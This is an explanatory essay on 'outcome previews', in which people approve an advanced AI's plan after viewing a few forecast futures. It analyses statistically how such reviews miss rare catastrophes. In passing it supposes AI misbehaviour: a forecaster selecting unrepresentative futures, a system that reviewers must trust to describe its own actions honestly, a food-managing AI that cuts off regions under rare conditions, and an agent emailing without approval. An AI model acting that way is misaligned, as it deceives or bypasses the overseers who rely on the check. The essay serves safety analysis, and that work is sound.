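# Judging a forecast future from a few samples: unrepresentative sampling and missed tail outcomes

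## Approving a plan by looking at forecasts of its results

An outcome preview is a forecast of a plan's results that people see before they approve or reject the plan. Writers on advanced AI have suggested previews as a safeguard for systems whose plans are too large or intricate for anyone to check line by line. Someone who cannot follow the reasoning behind a fifty-year economic programme can still recognise a famine in a description of its results. In these proposals, an AI system (the forecaster) predicts the results and produces the preview. A group of people (the reviewers) then studies the preview, and the plan goes ahead only if they approve.

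A large plan could unfold in an enormous number of ways, and reviewers have time to look at only a handful, usually chosen by the forecaster. A plan can therefore pass review despite a serious chance of disaster, even if the reviewers are careful and everything they see is accurate.

### The Last Judge

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) discusses an early version of the idea. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposed goal for a very powerful AI: do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes only where they largely agree.

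If programmers defined this goal incorrectly, the AI would pursue the wrong thing with great power. Yudkowsky therefore considered whether they should "peek" at the extrapolated outcome before irrevocably starting the system. He also considered having them instead appoint a Last Judge, someone known for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and return one bit, 1 or 0.

The restriction to one bit is there because programmers who could look at the future and then adjust it would be shaping humanity's fate to their own taste, which Yudkowsky counted as taking over the world. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He would allow a team about three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and he thought a team that needed more was incompetent. Another reason to limit attempts is that a search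 for futures that look good may find some that look good but aren't, a problem later writers discussed under the name "siren worlds".

Yudkowsky was not sure that anyone should preview a plan's results at all. He asked what Americans in 1800 would have thought of America in 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad to see slavery gone, but most of them would have been horrified by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He expected any preview of the far future to horrify present-day people in some way, however well things go, because moral views change as things improve. Reviewers who reject every future that shocks them would therefore reject futures better than their own time.

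Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, illustrates the same problem with ancient Greeks who build the machine. They might look at the forecast, find no glorious deaths in battle, and scrap a good future, or they might refuse on principle to look and miss a design mistake that turns the world into paperclips. Looking lets the builders catch errors, but it also tempts them to override a result they merely dislike. One remedy on the page is to have a single volunteer look and answer only 1 or 0 from a room rigged with explosives that go off on a 0, so that nothing else the volunteer has learned can reach the programmers.

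The 1800 example concerns reviewers who wrongly say no. Missing a catastrophe is the opposite mistake, a wrong yes, and the review described in Yudkowsky's paper could also lead to it. He writes of peeking at "the outcome", in the singular, but he also expected some of humanity's future to have "spread", his term for cases in which extrapolation yields several possible answers, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He wanted the AI to calculate the spread and leave options open. When a future has a lot of spread, a Last Judge can see only one possible outcome, several of them, or somebody's summary of them all.

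### Ratification by an oracle

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses human review, which he calls ratification. He uses "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions and "sovereign" for an AI that acts on its own in the world, possibly towards very long-range goals. Before anyone launches the sovereign, an oracle reports what the sovereign would do, and people decide whether to go ahead. This might bring a catastrophe to light in time. But Bostrom notes that the report may also reveal facts about the intended future that make the project's sponsors less willing to defer to the AI's mandate. Not knowing who gains and who loses can help people agree in advance, and a preview removes some of that ignorance.

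Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, replied that one side of this balance far outweighs the other. If there is a substantial chance that the AI will destroy the world, she argued, nobody should give up an effective check because the sponsors might demand a larger share of the proceeds. If the lost ignorance matters, adding randomness to the arrangement could restore some of it.

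That seems right if the check is effective, but Grace herself had doubts about this. In Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 15*, her notes on an earlier chapter, she observes that the future is very big compared with a human brain or a short conversation, so an AI describing it would have to leave out almost everything. She also notes that human review takes labour and slows the AI down, and that closely supervised systems may be unable to compete with freer ones, especially where the supervision serves mostly to avoid terrible but unlikely outcomes. A preview is most needed for those outcomes, but because they are unlikely, most reviews will look like wasted effort.

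### A small version for present-day agents

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as planning a trip, already ask people for approval, usually one action at a time, but they sometimes fail to ask. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly all the participants were dissatisfied when the agent sent an email without first showing it to them. The paper recommends a preview and an explicit confirmation before any action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders, though it acknowledges that previewing every step of a long task may be infeasible. Such a preview shows the action, in this case the text of the email, but the user still has to imagine what the recipient will do after reading it.

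Gaole He and Brian Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, propose showing users the consequences of a plan as well as the plan itself. In their approach, called simulation-in-the-loop, the agent generates several future trajectories and shows them to the user before committing to any. In their example, an agent planning a trip across several cities favours Path A, a cheap itinerary with a one-hour connection. Without simulation, the user sees only that proposal and may well accept it. With simulation, the user also sees that the short connection brings a 30% risk of delay, and can compare Path A with other options. Path B, a later flight with a longer layover, avoids that risk and costs $50 more. Path D uses a different arrival airport, which the user had not considered.

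Anyone who builds such a preview has to settle three things:

- Depth is how far ahead the simulation runs. A preview of the trip that stops at the first landing never reaches the missed connection. Looking further ahead reveals more, but uncertainty compounds and the user has more to absorb.
- Breadth is how many futures the user sees. With Path A alone on the screen, the user learns nothing of B or D. With too many paths the user cannot compare them, and near-copies of one path add nothing.
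- Granularity is how much detail each future contains. A coarse sketch ("arrive in the evening") is quick to produce but may omit the length of the connection. A detailed simulation takes longer.

This perspective paper reports no experiment, so it offers no evidence that travellers would choose better with the display. He and Lim also acknowledge that language models simulating the future may hallucinate, omit important dependencies, or produce overly optimistic trajectories.

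The traveller example is also easier than reviewing a large plan because Paths A, B and D are different actions, and the screen shows the chance of trouble as a percentage. Reviewers of a fifty-year plan consider one course of action and the many ways it could turn out. If the traveller saw twenty simulated trips along Path A with no percentage, about six would include a delay, and the traveller would have to estimate the risk from that count. This works tolerably well for a common, minor mishap.

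### Twenty futures, fifty years, fifty lives

A future is one complete course of events that could follow from the plan. The forecast distribution is the set of futures the forecaster considers possible, with the probability it gives each one. For Path A, if delay is all that matters, the distribution is 0.3 for a delay and 0.7 for no delay. A plan that affects the whole world has too many possible futures to list, so the forecaster would generate them one at a time instead.

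A sample is a future drawn from the forecast distribution for reviewers to see. A set of futures is a random sample if each future's chance of being drawn matches its probability in that distribution. Over many random draws, an event with probability *p* appears in about a fraction *p* of the futures, which is why reviewers can infer anything about the futures they have not seen. Choosing futures any other way is selection, whatever the motive. He and Lim recommend filtering out trivial and near-identical trajectories to spare the user's attention. This is sensible for a traveller, but it is also selection. After such filtering, an event that appears in one of four displayed futures may have a probability far from 25%.

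A tail outcome is one with low probability and extreme consequences, named for the thin ends of a distribution curve. Tail outcomes matter more than their frequency suggests because expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even if the other 99% of futures are very good. Knowing what the typical future looks like does not help reviewers detect such a risk.

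Suppose an AI system proposes a plan for managing the world's food, energy and medicine, and a panel sees 20 forecast futures, each covering 50 years and following 50 people. These numbers are invented, but they are generous to the reviewers. At ten minutes for each of the 1,000 life stories, a panel member would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to go through them all. Even then, each future would follow only one in every 160 million of the world's eight billion people.

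### From the plan to the verdict

Such a preview has five steps. Someone finalizes the plan, the forecaster produces a distribution of possible futures, someone or something chooses 20 of them, the forecaster presents those 20 in a form people can understand, and the panel gives its verdict. Each step can lose information, and later steps cannot restore it unless someone returns to an earlier step.

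A plan such as "keep the food supply secure" leaves thousands of decisions to the AI that carries it out, and the forecaster has to guess what that AI will decide. If the AI decides differently, the panel has approved something that never happens. Bostrom's arrangement carries this risk because one system describes what another would do. Bostrom also mentions systems that describe their own actions in advance, which reduces the risk but makes the preview depend on the honesty of the system under review.

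The forecast distribution may itself be wrong. The difference between it and what would actually happen is called model error. If the forecaster doesn't account for a crop disease that the plan would spread, none of its forecast futures will include the resulting famine, so the panel won't find it no matter how many futures it looks at.

Suppose instead that the forecaster does know of the disease and gives the famine its correct probability. The 20 futures shown to the panel can still leave the famine out. If they were drawn at random, this happens by bad luck, at a rate one can calculate. But someone may have selected them, in which case the omission depends on who chose them and why. The panel may be unable to tell which process was used.

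Rendering can hide important outcomes, though it is easy to overlook because it seems like mere presentation. It reduces the vast quantity of data in a simulated half-century to 50 biographies for the panel. A famine in one of the chosen futures might affect none of the 50 people, or affect one of them and take up half a sentence. Grace's point about summaries applies here, as does her worry that an AI that misunderstands people's values will not know which details to highlight. Researchers can study rendering separately from the other steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an AI agent, using one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces contained identical facts, but one listed them in order of time and the other organised them around the cumulative consequences of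 the agent's actions. Any difference between those two groups would come from the arrangement. The volunteers judged an agent's requests rather than simulated futures, so the experiment is related to the outcome preview but does not test it directly.

The verdict then reduces everything the panel noticed to a yes or a no. A reviewer with a nagging doubt about the fourteenth future may vote yes, just like a reviewer with no doubts, and the vote doesn't record the difference. The Last Judge has the same defect, because its judge is limited to a single bit to prevent them from steering the outcome.

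A veto must also stop the plan. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an essay on LessWrong, lists ways in which the veto could fail. A construction fault might keep it from triggering. Reckless people might remove it because they are sure their goal is correct. Sensible people might disable it after several vetoes if they conclude that it is probably malfunctioning and that a dangerous rival is about to launch. The judge in this essay is an extrapolated version of a person, whose reactions could differ from that person's own, but a team could dismiss or overrule a panel of ordinary people for the same reasons. The essay compares the judge's off switch to a seatbelt, which becomes dangerous when the driver believes that it protects against every effect of a crash. Similarly, a team that would never have launched an unreviewed plan might launch a reviewed one because 20 sampled futures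 looked fine.

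## How many sampled futures it takes to see a rare catastrophe

Suppose the forecaster is honest, its forecast distribution is correct, the panel's 20 futures are a random sample, and the reviewers recognise every catastrophe they see. They can still miss a rare catastrophe because, by chance, none of the sampled futures contains it. How often this happens depends on the catastrophe's probability and the number of futures drawn.

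### The chance of missing it

If a catastrophe has probability *p*, a randomly sampled future avoids it with probability 1 − *p*. The samples are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and *n* futures all avoid the catastrophe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, the probability that none of 20 sampled futures contains it is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so about 82 panels in 100 would see no catastrophe. If the chance is 0.1%, about 98 in 100 would miss it. But the traveller's delay, which has a 30% chance, would fail to appear in 20 simulated trips less than once in a thousand.

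A society that relied on previews would review many plans, so its chance of missing at least one catastrophe would grow. If 100 plans each carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, and panels approved every plan with a clean preview, about 82 would go ahead. The chance that at least one of the 82 ended in catastrophe would be 56%.

If a panel will tolerate, say, a 5% chance of missing the catastrophe, it needs *n* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*) futures, rounded up. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same expression to decide when an experimenter who keeps observing no events may stop.

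| Probability of the catastrophe | Chance that 20 futures all miss it | Futures needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time for one person to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 | 6 weeks |
| 5% | 36% | 59 | 12 weeks |
| 1% | 82% | 299 | 14 months |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 | 12 years |

The reading times again assume ten minutes per life story. For small probabilities, the number of sampled futures needed is close to 3/*p*, so a catastrophe ten times rarer requires about ten times as many samples.

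A larger panel of 150 people, each reading 20 futures, could get through 3,000 in about four weeks, which doesn't seem excessive for a plan that affects everyone on Earth. But about three of them would see a catastrophe that occurs in 0.1% of futures, and those three would have to persuade colleagues who had seen only good futures.

For catastrophes that strike a whole future, the sample size is the number of futures, not the number of life stories. The original panel reads 1,000 life stories, but the 50 people in one future live through the same famine or the same peace, so together they count as one sample.

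The same arithmetic applies to testing language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found requests for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

### Fifty-nine runs of a reactor accident

Nuclear engineers use the figure of 59 in the table as a working rule. In a large loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks, water escapes from the reactor and the fuel heats up. US rules limit the calculated temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel to 2,200°F. Engineers can simulate the accident, but they don't know the exact value of every input, such as the reactor's power at the moment of the break.

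*Limiting Rods Selection in Large Break LOCA Analysis with the RELAP5-3D Code* (Zhang, Bayless and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual procedure. Engineers run the simulation 59 times, drawing all the uncertain inputs at random each time, and take the highest temperature. They can then state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes are no hotter than that. The statement is wrong only if all 59 runs missed the hottest 5% of outcomes, which happens less than one time in twenty.

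Engineers call the general version Wilks's formula, after the statistician Samuel Wilks: 1 − γⁿ ≥ β, where γ is the fraction of outcomes to cover and β is the confidence. According to Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to nuclear safety in the early 1990s. In 2008, two members of Spain's nuclear regulator described it in the European Nuclear Society's *TopSafe2008 transactions* as the basis of the most widely used realistic methods of accident analysis.

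*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) criticizes the rule because a second set of runs may produce a considerably different maximum, so two analysts of the same reactor can report different safety margins. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the rule on a standard bell curve, whose true 95th percentile is 1.645. The 59-run limit was 2.313, about 41% too high. They recommended using the fourth-highest result of 153 runs as the limit, which varies less between sets of runs and overshoots by less.

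For a reactor, overshooting is the safer error. The rule would be much less reassuring for an outcome preview. The engineers start with the pipe already broken, and Zhang and colleagues also assume that one of the three emergency cooling systems in the intact loops has failed. The 5% that the rule leaves uncovered is therefore 5% of the cases of an already rare accident. If a pipe broke once in 10,000 years (an invented figure), an uncovered case would occur once in 200,000 years. A panel draws from everything the plan might lead to, mostly ordinary life, so 5% uncovered could mean a 5% chance of catastrophe.

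Blatman and colleagues give an example closer to the panel's position. A nuclear operator measured 21 objects from a large stock of waste, and the most contaminated had 156.67 becquerels of caesium-137 per square centimetre. Wilks's formula gives 95% confidence that no more than 13.3% of the stock exceeds that level. Assumptions about the shape of the distribution lowered this limit to 7.1%, but Blatman and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to check.

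### What a clean preview proves

Suppose all 20 futures look good. Statisticians call it a zero-numerator problem when an event could happen but hasn't in any of the cases so far. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, repeat examples from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, including a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatal crash.

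The usual answer is the rule of three. If an event hasn't occurred in *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. (The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for more than 30 patients. It was addressed to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations.

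For smaller samples, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives it by setting the miss formula equal to 5%. With 20 futures, the exact limit is 13.9%, compared with 15% from the rule of three. By this common standard, seeing no catastrophe in 20 futures doesn't rule out one with a probability of about one in seven.

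If the risk were above 13.9%, fewer than one panel in twenty would get a clean preview, but the true figure may be far lower, so 13.9% isn't a good estimate of the risk. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy* gives the example of an event with a probability of 0.5%, which passes the 299-draw test for 1% about 22% of the time. Passing is the correct result, since 0.5% is below 1%, but for a catastrophe that kills everyone, a 0.5% probability still means 40 million expected deaths.

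Reviewers can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a clean preview should change their minds, provided they state what they believed beforehand. Suppose they think it equally likely that the plan is entirely safe and that it carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. A safe plan would always produce 20 clean futures, and the risky plan would do so with probability 0.82. After 20 clean futures, the odds that the plan is safe are therefore 1 to 0.82, or about 55 to 45. Four weeks of reading have raised the panel's confidence that the plan is safe from 50% to 55%. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, expected deaths have fallen from 40 million to 36 million.

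After 299 clean futures, the odds would be about 95 to 5 that the plan is safe. A catastrophe is much more informative than a clean future, because a safe plan never produces one. Even one among the 20 would prove the plan unsafe.

Real reviewers would consider more than two possible levels of risk, and with so few draws their conclusion depends heavily on what they assumed beforehand. Winkler and colleagues compare several standard ways of expressing ignorance about a probability. If the reviewers start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after 20 clean draws they should be 95% sure that the risk is below 13.3%. With the Jeffreys prior, another conventional choice that puts more weight near 0 and 1, the figure is 9%. Other priors that some statisticians defend can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

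Winkler and colleagues prefer to use real prior knowledge. In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a dye that radiologists inject before a scan causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000. A new dye causes none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. Assuming beforehand that the new dye is probably about as safe as the old one lowers the corresponding limit to 0.11%. That assumption is reasonable because the old dye's risk is well known, but nobody has a comparable record for fifty-year plans to run the world's food supply. If a panel started with an optimistic guess about such a plan, the limit it calculated would largely reflect that guess.

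They also warn against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate in later calculations, because it can understate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate, and with that rate the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With their best estimate of the rate, it was 5.3%.

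Reviewers could make a related mistake when comparing plans. If they saw 20 futures without a catastrophe for one plan and 100 for another, the upper limits on the chance of catastrophe would be 13.9% and 3%. The second plan would look far safer only because it had more samples.

### Kinds of outcome that nobody has seen

A panel may also worry about outcomes that no reviewer has thought to look for. Good–Turing estimation addresses this. I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea Alan Turing had during their wartime codebreaking.

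*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. If 3 of 20 draws are red, the obvious estimate of red's probability is 15%. Estimating every colour's probability this way leaves none for colours that haven't been drawn. The total probability of those unseen colours is called the missing mass, and it is also the chance that the next ball will have a new colour.

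The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of colours seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. The last ball drawn had a new colour only if no earlier ball shared it, which means that its colour appears once in the whole sample. The order of the draws is arbitrary, so any of the balls could have come last. The fraction of balls whose colour appears only once therefore estimates how often another draw would bring a new colour.

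Suppose the panel sorts its 20 futures into kinds. Eleven show steady improvement, six show a recession followed by recovery, one shows a border war, one an epidemic and one a mass migration. Three kinds appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the twenty-first future would be of a new kind is 3/20, or 15%. An extension by Good and Toulmin, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) also covers, predicts how many new kinds further draws would reveal. With these numbers, it predicts three more kinds in another 20 futures, which gives the panel a good reason to ask for more.

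The estimate is less useful for a single rare catastrophe. Suppose 99% of futures are ordinary and all of one kind, and 1% are catastrophic. In 82% of panels the catastrophe never appears. No kind then appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although the true missing mass is 1%. In about 17% of panels the catastrophe appears once, so the estimate is 5%, although both kinds have been seen and the true missing mass is zero. The estimate is therefore wrong in about 98% of panels, even though its average over all panels, 0.83%, is close to the average true missing mass of 0.82%.

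The missing mass is the total probability of outcomes that don't appear in a sample. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the Good-Turing estimator of this quantity has a worst-case expected squared error between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*. With 20 draws, the typical error in that worst case would be about 17.5 percentage points. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the missing mass is guaranteed to have a relative error that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

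The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers sort the futures. No two fifty-year futures are identical, so a strict reviewer could count each of the 20 as a different kind and estimate a 100% chance of seeing a new kind. A reviewer who sorted the same 20 only into "acceptable" and "catastrophic" would estimate zero.

Even if a missing mass of 15% is correct, it could belong to one kind of outcome or to 150 kinds at 0.1% each, and the unseen kinds might be harmless. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) partly addresses this by setting an upper limit on the probability of the most likely unseen kind. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) sets limits for all the unseen kinds together. One example is a New Zealand health survey that covered 75 types of cancer but recorded only 37. Applying the rule of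 three separately to each of the other 38 would give 38 chances to be wrong. A panel can avoid this by deciding beforehand to count any catastrophe as one event, so that the 13.9% limit covers famine, plague and war together.

### When the rare outcome carries most of the harm

If 1% of futures are catastrophic, and each good future is worth +1 and each catastrophic one −1,000, the true average is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or −9.01. The plan is therefore a bad one on this scale, but 82% of 20-future panels contain only good futures and average exactly +1.

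Panels that contain a catastrophe, by contrast, overstate the problem. The average is −49.05 with one catastrophe among the 20 and −99.1 with two. The average across thousands of pooled panels would approach −9.01, but no single panel of 20 can produce an average near that.

A panel would need about 9,900 futures to bring the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, down to 1 point. But to vote, it only needs to know whether the average is above or below zero, and in this example one catastrophe among 299 futures is enough to make the average negative. A panel of 299 would therefore vote correctly about 95% of the time.

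Most real harms vary in size. A famine may kill ten thousand people or a billion. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but contribute much of the total. Human height isn't heavy-tailed, since the tallest 1% of people contribute little more than 1% of everyone's combined height. Suppose instead that the harm in a future follows a heavy-tailed curve called a Pareto distribution, exceeding any level *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*^1.1. The average harm is 11, and the worst 1% of futures account for nearly two-thirds of it. About 82% of panels of 20 futures contain none of those worst futures. In these panels, the average harm is typically about 3.8, roughly a third of the true figure.

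Wars seem to behave somewhat like this. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, fitted a curve to the largest death tolls in the historical record of wars, with a ceiling because no war can kill more people than exist. The average implied by the curve, which they call the shadow mean, was almost three times the average of the recorded deaths when they included smaller conflicts as well as the largest. A later version of the work, in Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), also gives a factor of about three.

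Taleb argues that people underestimate war because the largest conflicts come at long and irregular intervals, so a quiet stretch looks like a lasting change. Reviewers can make the same mistake. Taleb and Cirillo found no trend in how often major conflicts break out, contrary to the popular view that violence has declined.

Their estimate relies on the fitted curve, and they describe the future average as highly variable, so the factor of three is rough. It can't serve as a standard correction for previews, since another kind of harm could have a thinner or thicker tail. A panel also can't easily fit its own curve. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for extrapolating from the largest observations, needs data from the tail, and a panel of 20 has on average one future from the worst 5%.

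### What twenty futures do catch

A small preview is very likely to reveal a common flaw. If a flaw ruins every future, *p* is 1 and the first future drawn will reveal it, as in Arbital's paperclip example, where the builders would need to look only once. Fewer than one panel in a million will miss a flaw that ruins half of all futures, and about one in a hundred will miss a flaw that ruins a fifth of them.

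Doctors use small samples in this way. Carter and Woolson discuss cisplatin, a cancer drug that, at an initial dose of 50 mg/m², may leave up to 31% of patients with permanent hearing loss. To test whether an added treatment protects hearing, researchers can begin with seven patients. If all seven keep their hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the added treatment is below 31%. Such a trial isn't meant to detect a side effect that strikes one person in a thousand, and seven patients would reveal almost nothing about one.

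Some of the worst fears about advanced AI concern faults that would appear in most futures, which is a strong argument for previews. If the builders give a powerful system the wrong goal, it will probably work towards that goal regardless of chance events such as who wins the next election. Different futures would then reach the same bad outcome by different routes. Twenty samples, or even three, would be a serious test for such a fault, and it would be foolish to skip that test because it can't also find a one-in-a-thousand accident.

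A small panel of sampled futures can also reveal the danger in a plan with many separate rare risks. Suppose a plan could fail in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 0.1%. A panel of 20 futures would miss any particular failure 98% of the time. But about 9.5% of futures would contain at least one failure, so 86% of panels would include at least one. Someone reviewing such a panel would learn that the plan is dangerous but wouldn't see most of the ways it could fail.

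A wrong goal is harder to find if it affects behavior only in unusual conditions. Suppose the AI that runs the food supply behaves well in normal years but cuts off whole regions to protect its reserves if two harvests fail in a row. The system has this fault in all 20 futures, but if a double harvest failure occurs in only 1% of futures, 82% of panels will include no such failure and so won't reveal how the system responds to one.

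## Whether the forecaster's own distribution contains the tail

The calculations so far assume that the forecast distribution is correct. Any real forecaster will get some probabilities wrong and may leave out some outcomes altogether, such as a famine caused by a crop disease it has no information about.

Sampling error is the gap between how often famine appears in the panel's sample and the probability the forecaster gives it. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of futures *n* grows, but drawing more futures does not change model error.

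Suppose the famine has a true probability of 1%, but the forecaster puts it at 0.1%. A panel of 299 futures would have a 95% chance of including the famine if the forecaster used the true probability, but at 0.1% the chance is only 26%. If a computer checked a million of the forecaster's futures, it would find about 1,000 famines, which would give a very precise estimate of the forecaster's 0.1% rather than the true 1%.

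Model error also limits how confident a clean preview can make reviewers. Suppose they start out thinking a plan is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. After 299 clean futures, they could be about 95% confident that it is safe. If they also allow a 10% chance that the forecaster, given a dangerous plan, would leave out the catastrophe altogether, their confidence is only 87%, and even an unlimited number of clean futures would raise it only to 91%.

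### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss the same problem in scientific reports on catastrophic risks. A report that puts a disaster at one in a billion has really estimated the probability of the disaster if the report's argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

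For an outcome preview, A means that the forecast distribution is accurate enough for the question at hand. The sampled futures are evidence only about the P(X|A) term in the formula.

Suppose a computer searches three million futures for catastrophes and finds none. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the forecaster's probability is about one in a million, which we can use as P(X|A). Suppose also that the forecaster has a 1% chance of being wrong in some important way, and that if it is wrong, the plan has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. The formula gives 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 101 in a million. This is about a hundred times the forecaster's one in a million, and nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the forecaster is wrong.

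P(X|not A), the risk if the forecaster is wrong, is the least certain number here. The table varies it and keeps the others fixed.

| Risk if the forecaster is wrong | Overall risk | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million | 16,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million | 88,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million | 808,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million | 8 million |

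Even in the most optimistic row, the risk is twice the claimed figure. More sampling wouldn't help, since reducing P(X|A) to zero would lower the risk in each row by only about one in a million.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an error could just as easily make the true risk lower than the estimate as higher. But when the estimate is close to zero, there is almost no room below it, so practically any value of P(X|not A) will be higher. The correction matters much less for common risks. If the forecaster put the catastrophe at 10%, the same assumptions about error would change the total only to 9.9%.

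A 1% chance of serious error isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would give it about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the risk it calculated. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the safety argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 paper, reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a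 black-hole disaster there. Nobody can really be that confident, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is so much greater.

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into errors of calculation, model and theory. A bug in a forecaster's code, for example, could cause a calculation error. They use "model error" in a narrower sense, for leaving out something that science already understands. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected lithium-7's contribution. If they had run their model ten thousand times with slightly different inputs, that contribution would have been missing every time. A theory error occurs when the relevant science doesn't exist yet. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

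Independent arguments can reduce the risk of error. The black-hole analysis gives three successive reasons for safety, so if black holes don't evaporate as physicists expect, other arguments still apply. A panel could likewise consult a second forecaster, but two forecasters that learned from the same records may have the same gaps.

### A forecaster that had never seen a strong storm

Weather forecasting is a good place to look for model error because outcomes are known within days. Since about 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have rivalled or beaten the older forecasting systems, which solve the equations of atmospheric physics. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a network could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A gray swan is a physically possible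 event too rare to appear in the historical record.

The researchers trained a network called FourCastNet on five versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015. The first was complete. The second left out every sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all the hurricanes and typhoons of Category 3 and above. It also removed a quarter of the data, so the third version, a control, was equally short but kept the strong storms. The fourth omitted strong storms only from the North Atlantic, and the fifth only from the Western Pacific. The researchers trained five networks on each version and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

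For Hurricane Lee in 2023, each version of the model produced 255 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Almost all the forecasts from the versions trained on the complete data or the control data reached Category 5, which in this dataset means a pressure below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa. A panel could have looked at all 255 of those forecasts and seen only moderate storms. Results were similar across the 20 storms. A few of this version's forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

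The five networks trained without strong storms all made this mistake, even though they started from different random settings. Their agreement wasn't evidence that they were right, because the same storms were missing from all their training data.

The networks did better when the training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean. Those that had seen no strong storms in the Western Pacific could still forecast some of the intense typhoons there, and matched the fully trained networks on 3 of 13. Training on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, apparently because they form by a different physical process. So the networks could apply what they had learned to a new ocean, but not to storms stronger than those they had learned from. A forecaster judging a fifty-year plan for the world's food may have no similar case to learn from.

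Sun and colleagues tested only one network, now an old one, and one kind of extreme. They expect the finding to extend to other models that learn similarly, but call the wider implications speculative.

### Seven thousand forecasts a day

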